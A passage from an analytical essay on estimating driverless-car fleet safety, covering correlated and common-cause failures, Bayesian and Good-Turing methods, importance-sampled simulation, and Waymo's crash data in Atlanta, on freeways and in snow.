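An assessor who doesn't know *m* or *r* can still estimate the design effect from the incident log, provided the clusters occur independently of each other. The estimate is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of failures. Waymo's dated roadworks entries in spring 2026 came in groups of one, five and seven, so the estimate is (1 + 25 + 49) ÷ 13, or about 5.8. Those 13 entries therefore give about as much information about the failure rate as two independent ones would, though an estimate from three clusters is very rough.

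Adding cars to the same storm provides limited extra information. *N* cars in one storm provide as much information as *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent cars, which can never exceed 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.01, a thousand cars are equivalent to 91 independent cars, and a million are equivalent to just under 100. An operator who wants to learn much more about storms therefore needs data from more of them.

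Applying a design effect of 10 to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes widens the interval for its crash rate from 0.58–0.78 to about 0.40–1.06 per million miles, still far below the human benchmark of 3.77. Nearly all 183 crashes would have to come from a single event before the interval reached the benchmark. The real design effect is probably close to 1, since most of these crashes were unconnected.

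But the design effect can only allow for clusters of a kind that has already occurred.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two hypothetical fleets have 500 cars each. Fleet A averages 10 independent crashes a year. Fleet B averages five, plus a 1-in-100 chance each year of an event that causes 500 more. Fleet B's overall average is 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 10 crashes a year, the same as fleet A's.

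| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| True average per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average in a year without the event | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 3.2 | 50 |
| Crashes in a 1-in-100 year | about 18 | about 505 |

The chance that fleet B goes ten years without the event is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In such a decade it has around 50 crashes and fleet A around 100, so fleet B looks twice as safe. The usual 95% interval for fleet B almost never contains its true average of 10 crashes a year. The interval runs from 3.7 to 6.6 crashes a year in a decade without the event, and from 50 to 60 in a decade with one event, when fleet B has about 550 crashes.

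Ten years without the event are very little evidence of how likely it is. If its yearly chance were as high as 26%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten years, and fleet B's true average would be about 135 crashes a year. Running more cars would not improve the estimate much. A fleet twice the size would collect twice the miles in a year, but it would go through only one year of storms, earthquakes and software releases. The event might also cause 1,000 crashes instead of 500.

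If each crash does the same harm whenever it happens, the two fleets are equally safe in the long run. But an assessor can't use the crash record to distinguish them from a fleet that really does average five. The assessor has to estimate the chance of the large event another way, such as by analyzing what the cars share.

### Two cars in the same condition

A formula from software engineering connects correlation to concentration. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a backup scheme in which several teams separately write programs for the same task and the computer takes a majority vote of their outputs. They asked how often the programs would fail on the same input. The same algebra applies to two cars that meet the same driving condition.

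Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a car fails in condition *x*. Assume that once the condition is fixed, the two cars fail independently. Then:

1. In condition *x*, the chance that both fail is *p*(*x*)².
2. Over all the conditions the pair might meet, the chance that both fail is the average of *p*(*x*)².
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that gives

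chance that both fail = (average of *p*)² + variance of *p*

The squared average is the estimate that assumes independence. It leaves out the variance, which is zero only if the cars are equally likely to fail in every condition.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails in one condition and a 0.6 chance in the other. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. But the chance of two tails is 0.16 in the first condition and 0.36 in the second, so the true figure is the average, 26%.

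When failures are rare, the gap can be very large. Suppose a very hard condition makes up 0.1% of all encounters, and a car fails in half of those encounters and never elsewhere. Its average failure probability is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If failures were independent, two cars in the same conditions would both fail with probability 0.0005², or one in four million. The true probability is 0.001 × 0.5², or one in 4,000, which is 1,000 times higher. In this simple case the multiplier is one divided by the hard condition's share of encounters, so it would still be 1,000 if the cars failed in only a tenth of the hard encounters.

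A fleet's low failure rate is not evidence that its cars fail independently. If the fleet fails rarely, and only in a few conditions, its failures will be strongly correlated among cars that meet those conditions at the same time.

The same arithmetic applies to two sensors in one car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object, partly because each subsystem then needs less testing. Suppose each sensor misses one object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object one time in 100 million. But if all the misses happen in fog, which covers 0.1% of encounters, each sensor misses 10% of the objects there. Both then miss the same object in 0.001 × 0.1² of encounters, or one in 100,000. An assessor who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint misses by a factor of 1,000.

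Two cars running the same software may fail together more often than the formula predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that identical copies of a program fail together when they receive identical inputs. In the example, the second car would fail every time the first did, and the rate of joint failures would double again. However, two cars never receive quite the same input, because one arrives a few seconds later or in another lane.

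Small differences of this kind can greatly affect whether software fails. Littlewood and colleagues cite records showing that Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software, survived 82% of software failures. They also cite an experiment in which researchers reran a failed program with a slightly altered input. It failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. An operator could find out how often its own faults would cause a repeat failure by replaying an incident in simulation with the car's position and timing slightly changed.

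### What happened when people wrote the programs separately

Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how failure probabilities vary between inputs. Knight and Leveson supplied some in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Programs entered the experiment after passing 200 acceptance tests. Each program got a different set of tests to avoid filtering out common faults.

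Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

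About half of the faults involved more than one program. One of these faults occurred in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at the chosen point can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others, so experience did not guarantee different mistakes.

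The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of separately written programs, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers, a small problem and too little testing. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

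In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also cited a later study led by NASA, which one of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on. That study, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, had also rejected independence.

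This is one side's account of the dispute, but it is convincing on independence. A voter compares the programs' outputs, so what matters is whether the programs fail together. The critics had a stronger point about scale. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson wrote that they didn't know whether the result extended to other applications. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still described fault correlation as a debatable topic in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

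Separate programs help much less than they would if they failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases and the average majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, whereas independence would have predicted a factor of several hundred. In one hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee's model, it takes 17 programs to reach the reliability that five would reach if they failed independently. For any input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

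Programs written by different methods may fail together less often. Their chance of failing together depends on whether the same inputs are hard for them, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case for such programs. Two cars from rival fleets with different software and sensors may therefore share fewer failures than two cars from one fleet, though they would still drive in the same fog.

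Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing a program several times. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it cheap enough that people are experimenting with it again. Making the versions cheaper doesn't stop them from sharing mistakes, and I expect versions written by one model to share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

 

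### The beta-factor model

Engineers who build nuclear plants have dealt with the same problem in hardware for decades. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common cause failure as several failures due to one shared cause, and warn that it can defeat redundancy. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability *p* into two parts:

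- a fraction *β* comes from causes that strike every component in the group at once
- the remaining 1 − *β* comes from causes that strike one component alone

For a main component and one backup, the chance that both fail is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

Suppose each component fails once in 1,000 uses and *β* is 5%. The common part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The independent part is 0.00095², or about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, compared with one in a million if the components were independent. A second backup would make the independent part negligible but leave the common part at 50 in a million, so it would hardly help. Reducing *β*, for instance by giving the backup a separate power supply, would help much more.

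Fleet B fits this model exactly. Each of its 500 cars averages 0.02 crashes a year, and *β* is 0.5. The common half of that rate gives a yearly chance of 0.01 that all 500 crash, and the independent half gives 0.01 × 500 = 5 crashes a year. For fleet A, *β* is zero.

The hard part is deciding which cars belong in the group. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause because they are similar in manufacturer, maintenance, environment or the like. A driverless fleet contains several overlapping groups that each need their own *β*, such as the cars on one release, the cars served by one support team and the cars in one flooded district.

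The model is also crude because, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail. That would be reasonable for the failure of a server that all the cars depend on, but too pessimistic for the San Francisco power cut, in which most cars kept moving for hours. More detailed models assign separate probabilities to two, three or more failures at once, but they need data on many past events. For a fleet that has never had a large common failure, *β* is mostly a judgement about the design.

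### Combining a judgement with a short record

Conservative Bayesian inference uses such a judgement without requiring assessors to claim more knowledge than they have. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the evidence. With very few failures, the result depends heavily on that starting distribution, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only a partial statement of belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the design meets its safety goal." It considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

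Zhao and colleagues take a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a design goal 100 times better. They ask how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. Before any deaths, the least favourable distribution has only two possibilities. Either the car just meets its goal, with rate *g* and probability 0.9, or it is just barely worse than a human driver, with rate *h* and probability 0.1. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that it meets the goal is

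0.9*e*^(−*gn*) ÷ [0.9*e*^(−*gn*) + 0.1*e*^(−*hn*)]

This reaches 95% at about 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence in the design, it takes 476 million. RAND's classical calculation, which uses no prior judgement, requires 275 million.

With the same 90% starting confidence, one death along the way raises the requirement in Zhao and colleagues' formula to about 1.6 billion miles. Much of that increase comes from how conservative the method is. The assessor's statement allows for a car that meets its goal to be almost perfect, in which case a death would be strong evidence that the car had missed the goal. An assessor who could rule out near-perfection would need fewer miles.

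The method also handles new software. Suppose a version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that its replacement is no worse. The replacement then needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the original design but has only a weak comparison to support the new one. This seems better than restarting the count after every change, provided the assessor has real grounds for the confidence.

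Zhao and colleagues assume that failures in different miles are independent, though they acknowledge this may not hold. Their calculation is therefore conservative about the assessor's beliefs but not about correlation. The 2022 work on possibly correlated tests, mentioned earlier, removes the independence assumption.

An assessor can also apply the method to shared events instead of miles. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, from studying fleet B's design, that the yearly chance of the 500-crash event is at most 1 in 10,000. After ten years without the event, the same formula, with years in place of miles, gives about 91% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 100. Reaching 95% would take about 75 years without the event. Nearly all of the confidence has to come from the study of the design, so that study deserves at least as much scrutiny as the mileage.

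### When harm grows faster than the number of failures

Averages are enough to compare two fleets if ten failures do ten times the harm of one. This is roughly true for dents and scratches. It is false when people can work around one failure but not several.

Suppose an ambulance can reach a hospital by three roads, and stopped driverless cars block each road 1% of the time. An average of 0.03 roads are blocked at any moment, whether or not the blockages are correlated. If the blockages are independent, all three roads are blocked together one time in a million. If they share a single cause, all three are blocked one time in 100, so the patient is cut off 10,000 times as often.

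The same is true of evacuation routes, where the emergency itself may also stop the cars. A wildfire can bring smoke, power cuts and a failing phone network while thousands of people are trying to leave. The blockages are then correlated both with each other and with the need for open roads. An average over ordinary days would miss both correlations. Waymo's cars caused a milder version of this problem when they delayed a fire engine and an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

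Hospitals also have limited capacity. A city can easily treat ten crash victims spread over a year, but 500 in one evening would outnumber its operating theatres, and some would die of injuries they would otherwise have survived.

Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of crashes in a year. The expected harm is then the square of the average plus the variance, by the same rearrangement as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. That gives 100 + 10 = 110 for fleet A and 100 + 2,480 = 2,580 for fleet B, about 23 times as much. The square is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real relationship between crashes and harm.

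Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If one stopped car blocks a single-lane street, an ambulance has to turn back, and nine more cars stopped behind the first add little harm. Ten failures on one such street then do less harm than one failure on each of ten. An assessor therefore has to look for the point at which people run out of alternatives, such as when the last open lane is blocked or the last free ambulance or tow truck is taken.

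### Human drivers fail together too

Human drivers' crashes are correlated too. Fog on a freeway can catch dozens of drivers in one pile-up, black ice can cause crashes all over a county in one morning, and drunk driving peaks on the same few nights. It would therefore be unfair to compare a fleet's worst day with an average day for human drivers.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies to human drivers, using their own failure probabilities. The earlier fleet fails in half of its encounters with a condition that makes up 0.1% of all encounters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers fail in 10% of those hard encounters and in 0.2% of all others.

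| | Average chance of failure | Chance that two in the same condition both fail | The same, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 0.05% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Human drivers | 0.21% | about 1 in 71,000 | about 1 in 227,000 |

Human drivers fail about four times as often on average as the fleet's cars, but two of them fail together only about one-eighteenth as often. Correlation multiplies joint failures by about three for human drivers, because the hard condition is hard for everyone, and by 1,000 for the fleet. The multiplier alone doesn't determine which is safer. If the fleet failed in only 5% of the hard encounters, it would have fewer joint failures than people do, even though its multiplier would still be 1,000.

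In a pile-up, drivers share a condition such as fog, but each crash also leaves wreckage for the next driver to hit, so one failure causes another. Driverless cars might do better if they keep longer gaps and brake sooner, and an operator can take its whole fleet off the road when a forecast turns bad, which no one can do with human drivers. However, human drivers have no equivalent of a bad software release, which can affect cars in several cities at the same minute, in perfect weather, whereas fog affects only the drivers in it.

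A fair comparison sets the fleet against human drivers in the same place on the same bad day. Police records include dates and locations, so anyone with access to them can calculate how strongly human crashes cluster, using the sum of squared cluster sizes described above. A fleet with about 183 injury crashes over several years has too few to compare single days usefully. Blocked roads and wrongful entries into closed lanes are probably more frequent, so counting those by date and place would show more about the fleet's worst days.

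## How to recalculate the average for a different mix of conditions

A fleet's average crash rate depends on the mix of conditions it has driven in, and that mix may be different in another city or winter. The assessor multiplies the existing crash rate for each condition by that condition's share of miles in the new mix, then adds the results, doing this separately for the fleet and for human drivers. An assessor who doesn't know the future mix can solve for the break-even share, which is the share of difficult miles at which the two averages are equal.

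### The break-even share

Suppose a fleet and human drivers have these rates of injury crashes per million miles. The figures are invented, with a very high crash rate for the fleet in difficult conditions.

| Condition | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.6 |
| Difficult | 8 | 60 |

If 0.5% of miles are difficult, the fleet averages 0.995 × 0.6 + 0.005 × 60 = 0.897 crashes per million miles, and human drivers average 0.995 × 4 + 0.005 × 8 = 4.02. The fleet has about 78% fewer. With more difficult miles, its average rises much faster than the human one:

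| Difficult share | Human average | Fleet average | Fleet compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 0.60 | 85% fewer |
| 0.5% | 4.02 | 0.90 | 78% fewer |
| 2% | 4.08 | 1.79 | 56% fewer |
| 5% | 4.20 | 3.57 | 15% fewer |
| 6.1% | 4.25 | 4.25 | equal |
| 10% | 4.40 | 6.54 | 49% more |

The break-even share follows from comparing the crashes the fleet saves with the crashes it adds:

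1. On a million ordinary miles, the fleet has 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 fewer crashes than human drivers. Call this gain *G*.
2. On a million difficult miles, it has 60 − 8 = 52 more. Call this loss *L*.
3. If a share *w* of all miles is difficult, the fleet breaks even when (1 − *w*)*G* = *wL*.
4. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Here that is 3.4/55.4, or about 6.1%.

The share of miles driven in difficult conditions would have to grow twelvefold, from 0.5% to 6.1%, before the fleet lost its advantage. That would be a very large change over a whole year, but not over one stormy evening. If half of an evening's miles were difficult, the fleet would average 30.3 crashes per million miles and human drivers would average 6. The formula works for any period, so an assessor should apply it to bad days as well as to years.

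Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1% |
| Fleet's ordinary rate falls from 0.6 to 0 | 7.1% |
| Human ordinary rate is 2, not 4 | 2.6% |
| Human difficult rate is 16, not 8 | 7.2% |
| Fleet's difficult rate is 120, not 60 | 2.9% |
| Fleet's difficult rate is 30 | 13.4% |
| Fleet's difficult rate is 12 | 46% |
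| Fleet's difficult rate is 8 or less | None |

Even if the fleet never crashed in ordinary conditions, its break-even share would rise only from 6.1% to 7.1%. Halving its crash rate in difficult conditions would more than double the share. An operator worried about a harder mix should therefore improve the fleet's performance in difficult conditions, even though they may account for few of today's crashes.

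The last row applies to any number of conditions. If a fleet is better than human drivers in every condition, no mix can make it worse overall. For example, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across five cities ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. If the crash rates in each city stayed the same, any redistribution of the fleet's miles among the five would leave the overall reduction between those figures. The advantage could disappear only if the fleet drove more in conditions where it is worse than human drivers, which could be hidden within the city averages or absent from those cities.

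The formula also assumes that the rate in each condition stays fixed when that condition's share of miles changes. That may be wrong when many cars face difficult conditions at once. During a power cut, for instance, the fleet's failure rate at dark signals can rise because remote assistants can't keep up with requests for help.

### Why the difficult rate is poorly known

The input that matters most is usually the one with the least data. If a condition makes up 0.01% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the fleet has driven about 27,000 miles in it. At 60 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes is 0.02713 × 60, or about 1.6, and the chance of seeing none is *e*^−1.6, or 20%, so a record of no crashes in that condition would not rule out a crash rate this high.

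Seeing a couple of crashes would hardly help. Two crashes in 27,000 miles give a rate of 74 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 9 to 266. With the other figures from the example, the break-even share could be anywhere from 1.3% to 79%.

An assessor needs around 30 crashes to estimate the rate to within about 30% with 90% confidence. At 60 crashes per million miles, that takes 500,000 miles in the condition. If the condition makes up 0.01% of all driving, the fleet has to drive five billion miles to collect them, which would take 24 years at four million miles a week, and the software would change many times in that period.

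The overall average limits how high the difficult rate can be, but that limit is very high. Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If all of them had happened in a condition that makes up 0.01% of its miles, the rate there would be 6,700 per million miles, so the average rules out only rates above that. For a condition that makes up 0.5% of miles, the limit is 134, which is more useful but still more than twice the difficult rate in the example.

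Waymo says it doesn't split its results into more categories because doing so would reduce statistical power. That is a fair reason not to publish a confident rate for each rare condition, but a weaker one for not publishing the number of miles and crashes in each. Even if those counts gave only a wide interval, an assessor could use it to see how much is unknown.

### Conditions the fleet has never met

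Some future conditions have no rate, because no car in the fleet has met them. Philip Koopman argues that such surprises may form a long tail, in which each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that a fleet keeps meeting new ones however many its engineers fix.

Two invented fleets show why the number of kinds matters. Both meet one surprise per million miles.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
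|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Kinds met in 271 million miles | All 10 | About 268 |
| Fall in surprises once engineers fix every kind met | 100% | Under 3% |

After 271 million miles, both fleets would have the same number of surprises on record, but the problem would be nearly over for one and almost unchanged for the other.

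Waymo responds to doubts about unusual situations by arguing that its fleet drives enough to meet them regularly. It gives the example of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and argues that its crash rate could not be so low if the cars handled such situations badly. This is convincing for anything a typical driver is likely to meet. Waymo (2026) equates 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, which implies at most 880,000 miles per lifetime. In 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have met a once-in-a-lifetime situation about 300 times. But there is roughly a 73% chance that it has never met a situation that comes up once in a thousand lifetimes.

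A new situation doesn't always cause a failure. A car that slows down for anything it can't identify may cope with thousands of kinds of object that no engineer listed. Koopman's argument is strongest where slowing or stopping is itself the wrong response, as in floodwater or on a railway crossing.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) argue that developers should concentrate on failures that look unremarkable but happen more often than exotic ones, which attract more attention than their likelihood justifies. Waymo's recalls for roadworks, floods and school buses fit that view, since every driver knows these conditions. But repeated failures are more likely to lead to a recall, so the list of recalls would look much the same even if the fleet also had many different one-off failures.

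### Estimating the chance of something new

A fleet's own log can help to distinguish a short list of surprises from a long tail. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ *n*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of encounters so far and *n*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

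If an encounter is the only one of its kind in the log, it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. This is true of exactly *n*₁ of the *n* encounters, so *n*₁/*n* is a natural estimate of how often new kinds turn up.

Suppose an operator sorts 20,000 requests to remote assistance by what confused the car, and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimate is 40/20,000, or 0.2%. If the fleet sends 5,000 requests a day, about ten a day will be of a new kind. In the earlier pair of fleets, the fleet with ten kinds of surprise would almost certainly have no kind that appeared only once. The other would have about 264 such kinds among 271 surprises, which gives an estimate of 97%.

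*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives a narrow example from real data. It describes human driving as movement between eight conditions, each combining location (at an intersection or between intersections), speed (fast or slow) and braking (on or off). Of the 56 possible changes between them, seven never occurred in the data and four occurred between one and four times, so at most four kinds appeared exactly once among more than 7,000 recorded changes. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next change is of a new kind is therefore below 0.06%. Some of the seven missing changes are physically impossible for a car.

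That figure is low largely because the categories are coarse. A scheme with only 56 kinds has no category for a flooded road or a police officer's hand signal, so neither could count as new. Recording sofas and ladders separately will also produce more new kinds than recording both as "object in road". An operator should publish its categories along with the estimate.

Correlation can also distort the estimate. If ten cars meet the same fallen tree, the log records ten encounters, and fallen trees no longer count as a kind of encounter that appeared only once. The analyst should count the tree as one event. The method also assumes that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones, so its estimate can't be relied on in a city with a different climate.

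### How simulation measures rare failures

Simulation can supply the missing miles in conditions that engineers can describe but cars seldom meet. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as evaluating cars in representative and dangerous situations, not only over total mileage. If a car handles 95 of 100 roadworks layouts correctly on a test track, the test has found five weaknesses, but it gives a failure rate of 5% only if those layouts are typical of real roadworks. Norden and colleagues add that reusing a small fixed set of tests tends to produce software that suits those tests and may do worse elsewhere.

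Importance sampling turns deliberately difficult tests into an estimate for ordinary traffic. The tester makes dangerous events more common than they really are, then gives each crash less weight to compensate. An invented example:

1. Start with the real frequency. Another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000. The automated car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per million trips.
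2. Raise the frequency. In the simulation, dangerous cut-ins occur on half of all trips.
3. Run the tests. In 10,000 simulated trips there are 5,000 cut-ins and about 50 crashes.
4. Weight each crash by the real probability of the event divided by its probability in the simulation: 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the number of trips: 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = one per million.

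Without the adjustment, the tester would need about 50 million trips to see 50 crashes. In general, if *P*(*x*) is the natural probability of a simulated trip *x* and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the trips that end in a crash

where *n* is the number of trips. The test must give some chance to every trip that could really end in a crash. If *q*(*x*) is zero for one of them, those crashes are missing from the estimate, and no weighting can restore them.

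Real traffic is harder to simulate because dozens of vehicles make thousands of choices, and altering all of them would make the weights very uneven. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) therefore altered very few choices. At each moment, a program scored every move a nearby vehicle could make by multiplying how often drivers make that move by how likely it was to cause a crash. The program then changed the behaviour of at most one vehicle, the one with the highest score, and left the others to drive naturally. This changed less than 2% of nearby vehicles' moves.

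In their follow-up, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when and how nearby vehicles should misbehave. The training discarded uneventful moments, which made up over 99% of the data in one comparison. In the resulting traffic, the tested car crashed about once in 310 drives, compared with about once in 6.3 million in natural simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests.

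The savings were very large. These are the numbers of drives needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first driving model | 43.9 million | 87,400 | About 500 times |
| 2021, second driving model | 141 million | 23,200 | About 6,000 times |
| 2023, two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | About 2,100 times |
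| 2023, real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| 2023, real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the track tests, a real Lincoln running open-source driving software reacted to virtual vehicles that the computer added to its view. Nobody drove the 25 million natural laps, so the figures in the last two rows of that column are calculated.

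### When the simulated mix is wrong

Importance sampling cannot correct a mistake about how common a condition is. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen on three trips in 10,000 rather than the assumed one. Every weight in the invented example is then a third of what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more simulations narrows the error bars but does not correct this error.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that altered traffic gives the same answer on average as their model of natural traffic. Whether that answer holds on real roads depends on the model. The 2021 model used only highway data from daylight driving on dry roads at 20 to 40 metres per second. The 2023 study covered more kinds of road, but it dealt mainly with road layout and moving vehicles. Feng and colleagues say that others could add weather, given enough data. Until the model includes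 fog or closed lanes, the 2,000-fold reduction in testing for cut-ins does not help with estimates for those conditions.

A model can also have the right events but the wrong details. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, give the example of a roundabout where simulated vehicles keep larger gaps than real ones, which produces too few crashes and makes an automated car look safer than it is. They tuned their own simulator to match crash records from a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and it then reproduced both ordinary driving and crashes there. They also modelled a German roundabout, but checked only ordinary driving there. Few public data sets include crashes, so repeating the full check elsewhere would be difficult.

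Norden and colleagues did include weather when they tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI, in simulated highway traffic. They counted a failure when the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision, and estimated one failure per 1,250 miles. The failures clustered in direct sun and heavy rain. In some of the sun cases, the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. The simulation left out driver monitoring and the radar that most cars with OpenPilot had, so the estimate shouldn't be taken as the system's real failure rate. The clusters are better evidence because they identify conditions to test on a track.

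Popov and colleagues gave the car the same chance of overlooking a hazard in each of their eight conditions, one at a time, to study how the fault's effects vary by place. At high speed, the fault caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them. At low speed, where the model includes only minor accidents, it did more harm at intersections. A city with more intersections would therefore have a different accident rate even if the software made mistakes just as often.

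They suggest using such a model to predict safety in another country or in future traffic. But they had no data for some important inputs, such as how often a correctly detected hazard still ends in an accident, so they tried a range of values. They also warn that once a fleet has driven enough to measure its accident rate directly, their model's estimate would be less certain than a direct estimate from the same data. The model is therefore most useful before a fleet enters a new place.

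An operator should publish the simulated rate for each condition separately, so that an assessor can recalculate the average without relying on the operator's assumptions about the mix of conditions. The assessor could take the share of snowy or rainy miles from local weather records, or the number of lane closures from the road authority.

### Atlanta and the move to new cities

The best evidence that performance carries over to different conditions comes from Atlanta. In June 2026, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles, and 94% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo also said the fleet had begun serving airports and its safety had stayed robust even though "the operating environment changed substantially". Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across locations strengthened the conclusions.

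An assessor can check this by predicting Atlanta's crashes from the other cities. In the later data, to the end of June, the fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles outside Atlanta. At that rate, it would have had 5.8 injury crashes in its 8.6 million Atlanta miles. It had about seven, compared with 56 expected from the human benchmark. With seven crashes, the interval for the Atlanta rate is 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles, so the true rate there could be two and a half times the rate elsewhere. Even then, the rate would be 74% below the human benchmark of 6.44.

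This is good evidence that ordinary city driving carries over to another warm American city. The record of serious crashes there is still too short to show conclusively how the cars compare with human drivers.

Waymo also chose the city, streets and date for the expansion that produced this result, and could hold back where its cars were not ready. A regulator deciding whether the fleet may drive everywhere in a state should not assume that Atlanta's result applies to roads Waymo has avoided.

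Waymo's cars handled flooding less well. The flooding that led Waymo to pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 happened during the period covered by the favourable Atlanta figures. A fleet can therefore keep its low crash rate in a new city and still fail there in a condition that seldom leads to an injury crash.

### Freeways

Freeways added a condition to the mix that city streets don't have, the closed freeway lane, and Waymo's cars repeatedly entered such lanes. An assessor could not have measured that failure rate from any number of city miles. Because the known entries caused no injuries, the assessor would also have had to base the calculation on wrongful entries per closure instead of injury crashes.

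Human drivers also crash less per mile on freeways than on city streets, which leaves a fleet less room to improve on them and makes *G* smaller. In the invented example, halving the human crash rate in ordinary driving lowered the break-even share from 6.1% to 2.6%. Even if a fleet's own crash rates, in roadworks and in ordinary driving, were the same on freeways as in the city, it would lose its advantage at a much smaller share of roadworks miles on freeways.

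Waymo says it intends to report freeways separately once it has enough miles for a statistical comparison.

### Snow

Snow is almost absent from Waymo's record, so the fleet's crash rate in it is unknown. An assessor can still calculate how high that rate would have to be to cancel the fleet's advantage. Rearranging the break-even formula gives

fleet's break-even rate in snow = human rate in snow + *G*(1 − *w*)/*w*

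With Waymo's overall figures, *G* is 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.1 crashes per million miles. Purely for illustration, we assume that human drivers have 7.5 injury crashes per million miles in snow, about twice their usual rate.

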